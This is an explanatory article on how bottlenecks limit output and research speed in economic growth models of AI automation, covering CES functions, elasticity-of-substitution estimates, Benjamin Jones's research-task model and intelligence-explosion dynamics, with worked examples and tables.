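# Bottlenecks to research progress and bottlenecks to output in growth models of AI automation

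## Levels, growth rates and what a bottleneck limits

Growth models of AI automation are sets of equations that economists and AI forecasters use to estimate what would happen to an economy if AI systems took over work that people do now. Most of these models contain bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or task that stays scarce and limits the result, even when other inputs are plentiful. For example, a building firm with one crane can put up towers only as fast as the crane allows, even if it has a thousand architects. A bottleneck can limit how many goods and services the economy produces with its existing technology, and it can also limit how fast research improves that technology.

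A thought experiment gives one reason for treating these limits differently. Tom Davidson had to choose numbers for how severe each bottleneck would be in the Full Takeoff Model, his simulation of AI automation. He imagined copying the most capable human minds into computers and running billions of the copies at a hundred times human speed. He thought the copies could speed up research a great deal, but could add far less to the supply of goods and services if technology stood still. For example, they might manage every bakery in the world superbly, but the bakeries would still have the same ovens.

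Davidson (2023) put figures on the contrast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He considered a case in which AI automates every cognitive task and the supply of AI workers is unlimited, but there is no additional capital (machines, buildings and equipment). He guessed that GDP would rise about sixfold, while hardware research would go about a hundred times as fast. He called this a "wild guess", and a footnote in his longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rise in output of about fourfold. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real economy or laboratory.

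The thought experiment combines two claims. The first is that the economy has a low *output ceiling*, the most it can produce with unlimited AI labour while technology and the scarce inputs stay fixed. The second is that there is a high *research-rate ceiling*, the most technology can improve in a year with unlimited AI labour while the scarce research inputs stay fixed. Neither claim implies the other. A sceptic could accept the sixfold limit on output and still deny that research could go a hundred times faster, arguing that laboratories wait for equipment too. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the sixfold limit applies to how much the economy produces, while the hundredfold figure applies to how fast technology improves.

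### A higher level and a faster rate

The level of output is how much an economy produces in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which that amount rises from one year to the next. An economy might produce 100 units a year and grow at 3%, roughly the recent pace of the world economy. A change could double its output to 200 units without affecting its growth rate, or double its growth rate to 6% without affecting its current output.

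| Output after | No change (3% a year) | Output doubles once, then grows 3% a year | Growth rate doubles to 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 103 | 206 | 106 |
| 10 years | 134 | 269 | 179 |
| 30 years | 243 | 485 | 574 |

The one-off doubling gives the higher level for about 24 years. After that, the faster growth rate gives the higher level, and the gap widens without limit. In the first year the one-off doubling looks like the larger acceleration, because measured growth is 106%, but growth returns to 3% in the second year.

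Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to illustrate a level effect. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were adopting electric light. Once they all had it, output per hour stayed higher but the extra growth ended. They contrast this with the compound microscope, an "invention of a method of invention", which made research more efficient and so, they argue, produced a sustained increase in productivity growth. Whether a better research method raises growth permanently depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and working that out requires an equation for research.

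### Tasks, substitution and the CES function

A task model divides production into separate tasks, each of which people, machines or AI systems can do. In Davidson's simplest example, people start out doing every task, and AI then takes over half of them. The example assumes that all the displaced workers move immediately to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each remaining task. AI does at least twice as much work on each automated task as people did, so output doubles. How much further output rises as more AI systems are added depends on how well extra work on the automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. Davidson's best guess was that unlimited AI on half the tasks would multiply output by at most a further four, to eight times its original level.

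The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input or task replaces another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If bakers' wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of ovens, and bakeries respond by using 5% more oven capacity per baker, σ is about 0.5.

A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a production formula in which σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs. With K for capital and C for AI labour, it is:

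Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital relative to labour. σ determines the exponent ρ, which is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ equals 1, and positive when σ is above 1. A fixed input caps output only when σ is below 1. For example, suppose α is one half, K and C both start at 1, and only C increases. If σ is 0.5, so that ρ is −1, ten times as much AI labour raises output from 1 to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function K^α C^(1−α), and the same increases raise output to 3.16 and 10.

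In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use a task model in which capital does the automatable tasks and people do the rest. They show that when capital is plentiful enough, the model reduces to a CES function of total capital and total labour. Automating more tasks changes the weights on the two inputs but not ρ.

### The production of ideas

Research has its own production function. The version that most models of AI automation use goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

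Ȧ = νR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as how much computation a dollar's worth of chip can perform. Ȧ is how much A rises in a year, R is the research input (such as chip designers' effort), and ν is a constant that converts effort into progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, νR^λ A^(−β).

The *parallelization exponent* λ determines how much faster research goes when more of it happens at the same time. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the researchers to double its pace. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that research differs from ordinary production because teams can duplicate each other's discoveries. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm contribute no more than one team would.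 He also points out that a λ below 1 does not by itself cap the pace of research. Each doubling of research input R speeds up progress by the same proportion, so the equation allows any pace if R is large enough. A research-rate ceiling requires a further assumption, for example that equipment limits how large R can become.

The exponent β measures *diminishing returns to ideas*, or how quickly further proportional improvements get harder as a technology advances. When β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve. This qualifies the microscope example. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, the technology starts at 100, and the existing research effort adds 3 points a year. A tenfold increase in effort adds 30 points a year, so growth jumps from 3% to 30%. After thirty years the technology has reached 1,000, compared with 190 under the old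 effort, and 30 points a year is again growth of only 3%. But the technology still gains those 30 points every year, whereas a one-off rise in output brings no further gains.

For technology to grow at a steady percentage rate, research input has to keep growing too. In Trammell and Korinek's account, technology grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research*, r. When research input grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the technology r times. In 2023, Davidson estimated r at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy.

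### AI labour

*AI labour*, C, is the work that AI systems do, counted in human-worker equivalents. It is the product of the number of chips, the computation each chip performs and the efficiency of the software. Trammell and Korinek illustrate its scale using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Doubling the number of chips, doubling their speed or halving the computation the software needs would each raise that to 20 million. Improvement in chips is *hardware progress*, and improvement in algorithms is *software progress*.

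Research improves software, and better software increases the supply of AI researchers, so software can speed up its own improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the simplest case, in which AI labour is the only research input and the stock of chips is fixed. AI labour then rises in proportion to A, and the idea production function becomes Ȧ ∝ A^(1+λ−β). If λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), growth is explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord expects some limit outside the equation to end this growth before then. He also notes that the model describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence. Counting AI labour in worker equivalents leaves out much of what a cleverer system could do, and in that respect may understate the effect of better software.

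### One formula in two equations

A CES function combines quantities of inputs into a single total. The total can be bread, GDP or research, as long as some of the inputs are poor substitutes for others. Davidson's account of how AI affects GDP therefore also applies to research if "GDP" is replaced with "R&D work done per year". The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Jones and Tonetti (2026) likewise automate the production of both goods and ideas in one task-based model. The value of ρ can differ between functions, and Davidson chose values that limit output much more tightly than research.

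Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows the same curve with two sets of labels. With ρ at −0.2, equal weights and capital fixed at 1, the curve rises with labour and levels off at about 32. If the vertical axis is output, the economy can become 32 times as large and then stops growing until something other than labour changes. In the second version, labour is AI research labour, capital is the computing power available for experiments, and the vertical axis is the pace of software progress, which can become 32 times as fast as it is today. Software that now doubles in efficiency once a year would at first double every eleven or twelve days. It would keep improving after that, but more slowly as ideas became harder to find.

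Let F(K, C) be a CES function of capital K and AI labour C. In the equation for goods, Y = A·F(K, C), a cap on F caps output until technology improves or capital accumulates. In the equation for ideas, F(K, C) replaces R, and a cap on it limits Ȧ, the yearly addition to technology, but not the level of technology, A. Since output is proportional to A, the pace of research then determines how fast the cap on output rises.

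The cap on the pace of progress also depends on the parallelization exponent, λ. Forethought puts the pace of progress directly on the left-hand side of the formula, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If λ were 0.5, a cap of 32 on research input would cap the pace of progress at only about 5.7.

### Notation

Authors in this field use the same letters for different things. The symbols below keep one meaning throughout.

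| Symbol | Meaning | Other uses to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Output of goods and services per year | Pace of software progress in Forethought |
| K | Capital; in software research, computing power for experiments | |
| L | Human labour | AI labour in Ord |
| C | AI labour, in human-worker equivalents | Computing power alone in Ord |
| A | Level of technology | |
| R | Research input per year | |
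| σ | Elasticity of substitution | Written ε by Trammell and Korinek |
| ρ | (σ−1)/σ, the exponent in the CES function | In many growth textbooks, the rate at which households discount the future |
| λ | Parallelization exponent | |
| β | Diminishing returns to ideas | Some papers use φ, which equals 1−β |
| r | Returns to research, λ/β | 1+λ−β in Ord; 1/β in the *Takeoff speeds report* |

The letter θ is especially easy to misread. Trammell and Korinek use it for the productivity of robots, and textbooks often use it for households' reluctance to shift consumption between years, so the formulas here avoid it. The definition of r also varies. Ord's r passes 1 exactly when λ/β does, so either can be used to tell whether growth explodes, but the two differ at values other than 1. For example, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, his r is 1.5 and λ/β is 2. Davidson's 2023 appendix counts λ separately from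 r, so its r has to be multiplied by λ to match λ/β.

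## The ceiling on output when technology is fixed

The height of the output ceiling depends on how much the scarce input matters in production and on how easily other inputs replace it. Suppose that AI systems can do every job people do, including physical work, so that AI labour C simply adds to human labour L. Capital K is the scarce input, and technology A stays fixed:

Y = A[αK^ρ + (1−α)(L+C)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

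Let K and L both equal 1 at the start, when there is no AI labour. The two weights add up to 1, so output starts at A. In competitive markets, where each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, α is also capital's starting share of income.

Now let AI labour grow without limit. With σ below 1 the exponent ρ is negative, so (L+C)^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the capital term remains. Output approaches A·α^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals σ/(σ−1), the ceiling as a multiple of starting output is:

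(1/α)^(σ/(1−σ))

With α = 0.4 and σ = 0.6, the exponent is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 2.5^1.5 is 3.95, so unlimited labour raises output about fourfold, as in Davidson's footnote. The value for α is realistic, since *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts capital's share of income in the US private business sector at 42% in 2023. The table shows how the result changes with σ, with α held at 0.4.

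| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.60 | 3.87 | 3.95 |
| 0.8 | 3.38 | 15.2 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 3.71 | 32.8 | 3,815 |
| 1 | 3.98 | 63.1 | No ceiling |

As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises very steeply and becomes harder to reach. Getting halfway to it takes about four times the starting labour when σ is 0.6, but nearly 300 billion times when σ is 0.9, so a ceiling that high has little practical effect. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, although each tenfold increase in labour still raises output only about fourfold.

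### Using cost shares

AI might also become unlimited at some tasks and leave the others as they are. Jones and Tonetti derive the ceiling for this case from the share of GDP that currently pays for the automated tasks, which they write as s. In a CES function, a group of tasks has the same share of total cost as it has of the sum inside the brackets. Unlimited output of the automated tasks removes their term, so the sum falls to 1−s of its former value. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the multiple by which output rises:

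(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The earlier formula is the case where s is labour's entire share of income, 60%, leaving 40% for capital. Cost shares are useful because statisticians already measure them, whereas nobody can directly observe what fraction of all tasks AI has automated.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI could do everything software now does, in unlimited quantity and at no cost, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this, a third of GDP, pays for such work. Unlimited output of this work would raise GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3 (the formula gives nearer 19%) and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple GDP at σ = 0.75.

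They use the software example to argue that σ must be below 1. If σ were 1 or above, unlimited software would make GDP infinite, even though software is only 2% of the economy. But software alone seems unlikely to provide unlimited housing or surgery.

The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so people whose tasks are automated contribute nothing afterwards. Matthew Barnett relaxed this assumption in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025). He used GPT-4o, a language model, to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and 34% were classified as possible to do remotely. With σ at 0.5, unlimited remote work would raise output to about 1.5 times its starting level if displaced workers stayed idle. If half of them moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would gain about a quarter more people. A CES function has constant returns to scale, so increasing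 all the scarce inputs by some percentage raises the ceiling by the same percentage. Output would therefore reach about 1.9 times its starting level, close to the doubling that Barnett reports for his pessimistic scenario.

### Baumol's cost disease

As labour becomes more abundant, its price falls. In a CES function, raising labour by 1% relative to capital lowers labour's relative price by about 1/σ per cent. With σ at 0.6, multiplying labour by ten while capital stays fixed divides its relative price by 46, so the ratio of spending on labour to spending on capital falls to about a fifth of its previous level. In the earlier example, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 24%. With a thousand times as much labour, it drops to 1.5%.

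Labour's share of income falls as output approaches its ceiling, because an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%. At the start, 1% more labour adds 0.6% to output. After the thousandfold increase, it adds only 0.015%.

Baumol's cost disease is the rise in the relative price of the scarce side of the economy, where productivity improves slowly. The economist William Baumol studied the rising cost of live performance in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but orchestras have to compete for staff with industries in which machines have raised output per worker. The price of a concert therefore rises relative to the price of manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, slowly improving activities take up a growing share of spending, and the economy's growth rate moves towards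 theirs.

Farming followed this pattern. It made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, and Epoch AI puts it at 1–2% of US GDP today. But Barnett also points out that the British textile industry's share of the economy grew during the Industrial Revolution, because powered looms and spinning machines made cloth much cheaper and people bought so much more of it. Automation there had a large effect on growth.

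Since 2000, computers have looked more like farming, with a falling share of income despite rising output. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private-sector income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A σ below 1 predicts this falling share. The decline is weaker evidence about AI, because a computer that still needs a person to decide what it should calculate may be a poorer substitute for people than an AI worker would be.

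Cost disease raises costs for buyers, but it also raises the income of whoever supplies the scarce input. If that input is human work, the people who do it receive a growing share of income. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, therefore argues that bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. If the scarce input is machinery, the gains go to its owners.

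### From a higher level to a growth rate

A ceiling does not determine how quickly output reaches it. If a fourfold gain takes ten years, growth averages about 15% a year, or 14% at the continuously compounded rates that growth models use. If it takes thirty years, the average is below 5%. In both cases, this source of growth ends when output reaches the ceiling. Even a low ceiling can allow a decade of very fast growth by historical standards. Barnett notes that even doubling US GDP over ten years requires growth of more than 7% a year.

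These figures hold capital fixed, but an economy that produces four times as much can also build machinery about four times as fast. The growth rate of capital is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation (the share of capital that wears out each year). Suppose capital starts at three times annual output, people save and invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Before AI labour arrives, capital grows at 0.20 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 1.7% a year. Once output has risen 3.95 times, it grows at 0.20 × 3.95/3 − 0.05, or about 21% a year.

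If AI labour remains abundant, output is proportional to capital, so it also grows at 21% a year and doubles about every three and a half years. Technology is fixed in this example, but the ceiling keeps rising because capital, which sets it, keeps accumulating. The ceiling's initial height affects the growth rate because it determines how much output is available for investment. The same calculation gives growth of 12% a year at σ = 0.5 and 5% at σ = 0.3.

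This result depends on several assumptions:

- AI labour has to grow at least as fast as other capital. AI systems run on chips, and physical work needs robots, so some of the investment has to go into those. Growth would therefore be somewhat slower than 21%.
- A unit of output has to keep buying the same amount of machinery. If mines, construction firms or machine-tool makers cannot expand at this pace, the cost of investment rises.
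- The saving rate has to stay at 20%. Trammell and Korinek point out that it could move in either direction. Higher returns may lead people to save more or less, but people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller part of their income than owners of capital, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving.
- Production must not need any other scarce input that cannot grow.

Human work is an input of that last kind if customers insist on it, the law requires it, or machines never learn to do it. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which people remain necessary for 5% of tasks, such as caring for a patient with dementia overnight or running a kindergarten class. If the number of people doing those tasks stays constant, unlimited output of the other 95% multiplies GDP by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If the remaining tasks started with 5% of all workers, needed no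 other input and could absorb everyone else, each would have 20 times as many people and GDP would reach 72 times its starting level. After that, GDP could rise only as fast as the workforce grows or people get better at the tasks, and more saving would not raise it.

Rapid growth in machinery may also fail to produce rapid growth in consumption. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, but producing consumer goods and services still requires people. If σ is below 1 in the consumer sector, human work limits consumption even if the stock of machines grows very quickly.

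Land and natural resources are fixed too, but economists disagree about whether they would limit output soon. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and world energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. The low income share shows that resources are not very scarce today, but not how easily the economy could do without more of them. With a share of 5%, the cost-share formula gives a ceiling of 20 times current output at σ = 0.5 and 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. At σ = 1, the case Trammell and Korinek focus on, growth from accumulation alone slows only gradually as land becomes scarcer.

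### Estimates of σ

Most evidence on σ for the whole economy concerns how easily capital substitutes for labour. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual factories to estimate that σ for US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7. Their estimate includes two responses to rising wages. Each factory can use more machinery per worker, and production can move to factories that already use a lot of machinery. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, used data on 61 US private-sector industries from 1987 to 2021 and found values around 0.5.

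Published estimates are higher on average, but they may be biased. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with a mean of 0.9. Imprecise studies tended to report larger values, as one would expect if researchers mainly publish statistically significant results, since an imprecise estimate has to be large to be significant. Correcting for this lowered the mean to 0.5. Giving more weight to the methods they preferred lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, though they acknowledge that this preference is subjective.

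Nearly all of this evidence puts σ below 1, which implies a ceiling under the CES function but leaves its height uncertain. With α at 0.4, a σ of 0.3 gives a ceiling of 1.5 times current output, while a σ of 0.7 gives 8.5 times. Young cites another survey, which covered 2,419 estimates for the United States and concluded that plausible values of σ run from 0.45 to 0.87. With the same α, those values give ceilings of 2.1 and about 460 times current output.

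Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for σ because in their model it measures substitution between tasks, which should be lower than substitution between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks and also change how much of each task they do. Estimates of capital–labour substitution include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper bound on σ. This reasoning suits their examples, in which the set of automated tasks is fixed. It is less convincing when AI labour is cheap enough to take over tasks that other machinery now does, because that would free that scarce machinery for tasks that only it can do.

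The averages also combine very different kinds of capital. In a group of European countries, Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found that information technology and intellectual property were substitutes for labour (σ above 1), while traditional capital was a complement (σ below 1). If AI resembles existing information technology, this suggests that it could replace workers easily and still leave output limited by buildings and machinery. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that the economy-wide σ is uninformative about substitution between AI and workers in particular firms or industries.

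### Extreme input ratios

The historical data cover a narrow range of capital-to-labour ratios. In Young's figures, capital per worker in the US private sector grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, reaching about 1.8 times its initial level. AI labour would change the ratio by a factor of hundreds or more in the opposite direction, towards more labour per unit of capital. Young explains that even within the observed range, data on input quantities and prices cannot identify σ without further assumptions. Firms might use more capital per worker because wages have risen or because new technology favours capital, and different mixes of these explanations imply different values of σ.

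Barnett looked for evidence in a larger shock, the 2020 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, while GDP fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He took this as a sign that remote work can easily replace in-person work, and his optimistic scenario uses a σ of 10. In that scenario, GDP has no ceiling and rises more than tenfold when the remote workforce grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

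A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, disputes both the estimate and its use. It argues that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones best suited to being done online, so the episode is weak evidence about tasks that stayed in person, and that government stimulus also supported GDP. More generally, it objects that a σ that is high near today's input ratios can fall a long way as those ratios change.

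The reply shows this with a model of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both need remote and in-person work, in different proportions, and neither can easily substitute one for the other, but customers readily switch between the two firms' products. At first, more remote labour makes accounting cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the economy-wide σ appears to be about 10. Once most spending has moved to accounting, further growth depends on substitution inside the firms, where σ is far below 1. In one version, the economy-wide σ starts slightly above 10 and output still levels off at about 2.3 times its initial level. The numbers are hypothetical, but no estimate made near the starting point could rule this case out.

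The error can also run the other way. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that can use its capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots that do human work. While wages are low, robots cost more than they earn, so nobody builds them, and σ between equipment and labour is exactly 1. As capital accumulates and wages rise, robots become profitable. Producers can then replace labour with capital at a constant rate, which makes σ infinite. An economist with data only from the earlier period would have had no evidence that σ would change.

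Growiec and Mućk (2015) developed production functions in which σ varies with the ratio of capital to labour, and fitted them to post-war US data. These functions need an assumed rule for how σ changes, and data from ordinary input ratios cannot show whether that rule holds at extreme ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) suggests that σ for a whole economy may not be stable, because it depends on adding together many kinds of capital that may have no common measure.

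## The ceiling on the yearly rate of research progress

Research combines inputs that replace each other poorly, as production does. An AI company needs ideas for experiments and also chips to run them on. A drug company needs candidate molecules and also patients to test them in. Let K now stand for research equipment, and let AI labour C do all the other research work. Putting the CES function inside the idea production function gives:

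Ȧ = ν[αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(λ/ρ) A^(1−β)

If σ is below 1, then as AI labour grows without limit, research input approaches (1/α)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, the same multiple as for output. The pace of research rises by that multiple raised to the power λ. For example, if equipment starts with a tenth of research spending (α = 0.1), σ is 0.5 and λ is 1, unlimited AI labour makes research ten times as fast.

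Technology keeps improving at this ceiling. It improves by the same amount each year if β is 1, and by a growing amount each year if β is between 0 and 1. In both cases, the percentage growth rate falls.

Better software increases AI labour, but this feedback weakens as research approaches its ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. If AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, r multiplied by the percentage by which 1% more AI labour raises research input must exceed 1. In the example above, that percentage is 0.9 at the start, 0.47 once AI labour has grown tenfold and 0.08 once it has grown a hundredfold. With Davidson's r of 1.25 for software, acceleration ends when AI labour reaches 2.25 times its starting level. Research input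 has doubled by then, so software progress on a fixed stock of chips would start slowing long before research reached its tenfold ceiling.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks

The formula above treats AI labour as one input that grows only in quantity, but AI can also take over tasks it could not do before. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models both changes. He divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, can do some. A laboratory has a fixed budget and gives a task to a machine only if the machine does it more cheaply.

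Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines do (γ), how productive machines are at those tasks (M), and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Jones measures bottlenecks with the CES exponent ρ, which he writes as θ. In the notation used here, and with λ equal to 1 as he assumes, the growth rate of technology is:

Ȧ/A = ζ·D·A^(−β) / Q, where Q = [γ(μ/M)^(1−σ) + (1−γ)(w/H)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

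D is the research budget and ζ is a constant. Q, the cost of one unit of research, combines the cost of machine work (the price of machines, μ, divided by their productivity) with the cost of human work (the wage w divided by human productivity H). The growth rate is the amount of research the budget can buy, multiplied by a term that falls as technology advances.

Suppose machines do half the tasks at a quarter of the human cost, and σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1). With the cost of human work set at 1, Q is (0.5 × √0.25 + 0.5)², or 0.5625, and a third of research spending goes to machines. If machines become infinitely productive at their half of the tasks, only the cost of the human half remains in Q. Q then falls to 0.5², or 0.25, so research goes 2.25 times as fast.

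For a small improvement in machines' productivity, the percentage speedup in research equals the percentage improvement multiplied by machines' share of research spending. Jones notes that labour receives about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, which leaves at most a third for machines. A 1% improvement in machines therefore speeds up research by about a third of 1%. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, and so does the benefit of improving them further. In the example, machines that are ten times as productive make research 1.7 times as fast and receive 14% of spending.

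A third of research spending goes to things other than labour, and much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. Jones calculates that if AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, research goes only 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger when AI also takes over work that people do now. The table applies his formula to infinitely productive machines that initially account for a third of research spending.

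| σ | Machines take over no more tasks | Machines take over half of human tasks | Machines take over 90% of human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 9 | 225 |
| 0.67 | 3.4 | 27 | 3,375 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 243 | 759,375 |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With σ at 0.5, this is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. Beyond that point, the required increase in machine productivity falls sharply as automation widens, from about 100-fold when machines take over 60% of those tasks to about tenfold when they take over 80%.

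Jones applies this to Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that think faster and better than leading scientists. If most of the work people do in a field has to happen outside a computer, these systems cannot speed up progress in that field tenfold. He expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. He also warns of "double bottlenecks", in which slow progress in some fields may then hold back the whole economy.

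*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from how much research it does per chip. Models that leave out the share of tasks imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which the paper calls implausible. On that view, a lab cannot make up for a missing ability by running more copies of the same AI system.

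Jones's multiples are also higher than a strict ceiling on the research rate would be, because his laboratory can buy more of whatever is scarce. In the case where the multiple is 225, spending on the tasks left to people rises from a fifteenth of the budget to all of it. If the same number of people kept doing those tasks, research would go only 15 times as fast. If the researchers whose work AI had taken over joined them, it would go 150 times as fast. One laboratory can approach 225 by hiring more people, but all the world's laboratories could not do so at today's wages. Jones defends his assumption of fixed wages on the grounds that research is only about 3% of the economy, but new researchers also need years of training.

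### Evidence on bottlenecks between research tasks

Jones takes ρ = −1 from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated a similar function for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found values below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. Their data show how research results vary with the people involved, which is only indirect evidence of how well machines can make up for a shortage of human work.

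Jones also points to Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole computer program when only part of it gets faster. If that part accounts for half of the running time, the program can run at most twice as fast, however fast the improved part becomes. The law uses the same harmonic average that ρ = −1 gives. He summed up the idea as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026).

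He argues from history that researchers already have tools far better than people at important tasks. In seconds, statistical software can run a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to advance ten times as fast as it used to. AlphaFold, an AI system, solved the hard problem of predicting the shapes of proteins, but drug designers still have to do many experiments after they know a protein's shape.

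This argument has two weaknesses. Nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, as Jones acknowledges. And if ideas become harder to find, even a large jump in research input raises the growth rate only temporarily. Steady progress after a powerful tool arrives could mean that the tool did little, or that progress would have slowed without it.

Better evidence could come from the tests that AI companies use to compare their systems. One of these, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system that PaperBench's developers tested in 2025 scored 21%. Jones suggests using such results to estimate the share of tasks AI can do, and varying the effort on each task to estimate ρ. An average score would be misleading for this purpose because failure on a small share of tasks can make a whole project fail, just as a rocket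 with 2% of its parts missing may not fly.

### A cap on research input

Jones's multiples apply at the moment AI improves, before technology has had time to advance. After that, a cap on the rate of progress could mean that research input stops growing, that the growth rate itself has a maximum, or that the scarce input grows and raises the cap with it. These three cases lead to very different levels of technology.

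If research input jumps and then stays constant, the growth rate g equals a constant times A^(−β). Each 1% improvement in technology lowers g by about β per cent. Since technology improves at the rate g, the growth rate itself falls at the rate βg. Starting from g₁ just after the jump, this gives:

g(t) = g₁/(1 + βg₁t)

The level of technology, as a multiple of its starting level, is (1 + βg₁t)^(1/β). It has no upper limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

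This example assumes a tenfold speed-up and a λ of 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the algorithms for training AI models become three times as efficient each year, a continuously compounded rate of 110% a year. Other estimates they list range from 1.5 to 10 times. For chips, the example assumes that computation per dollar grows at a continuously compounded rate of 37% a year, doubling about every 1.9 years. It sets β to 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. The software value is in line with Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which puts r for software at around 1, and the hardware value matches Davidson's r of 5.

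The table compares the speed-up with a baseline in which AI never speeds up research but research input keeps growing fast enough to maintain the old growth rate.

| Years after the jump | Software growth rate | Software level | Software baseline | Hardware growth rate | Hardware level | Hardware baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100% | 1 | 1 | 370% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 92% | 12 | 3 | 213% | 16 | 1.4 |
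| 2 | 48% | 23 | 9 | 149% | 94 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 20% | 56 | 245 | 79% | 2,300 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 111 | 60,000 | 44% | 42,000 | 40 |

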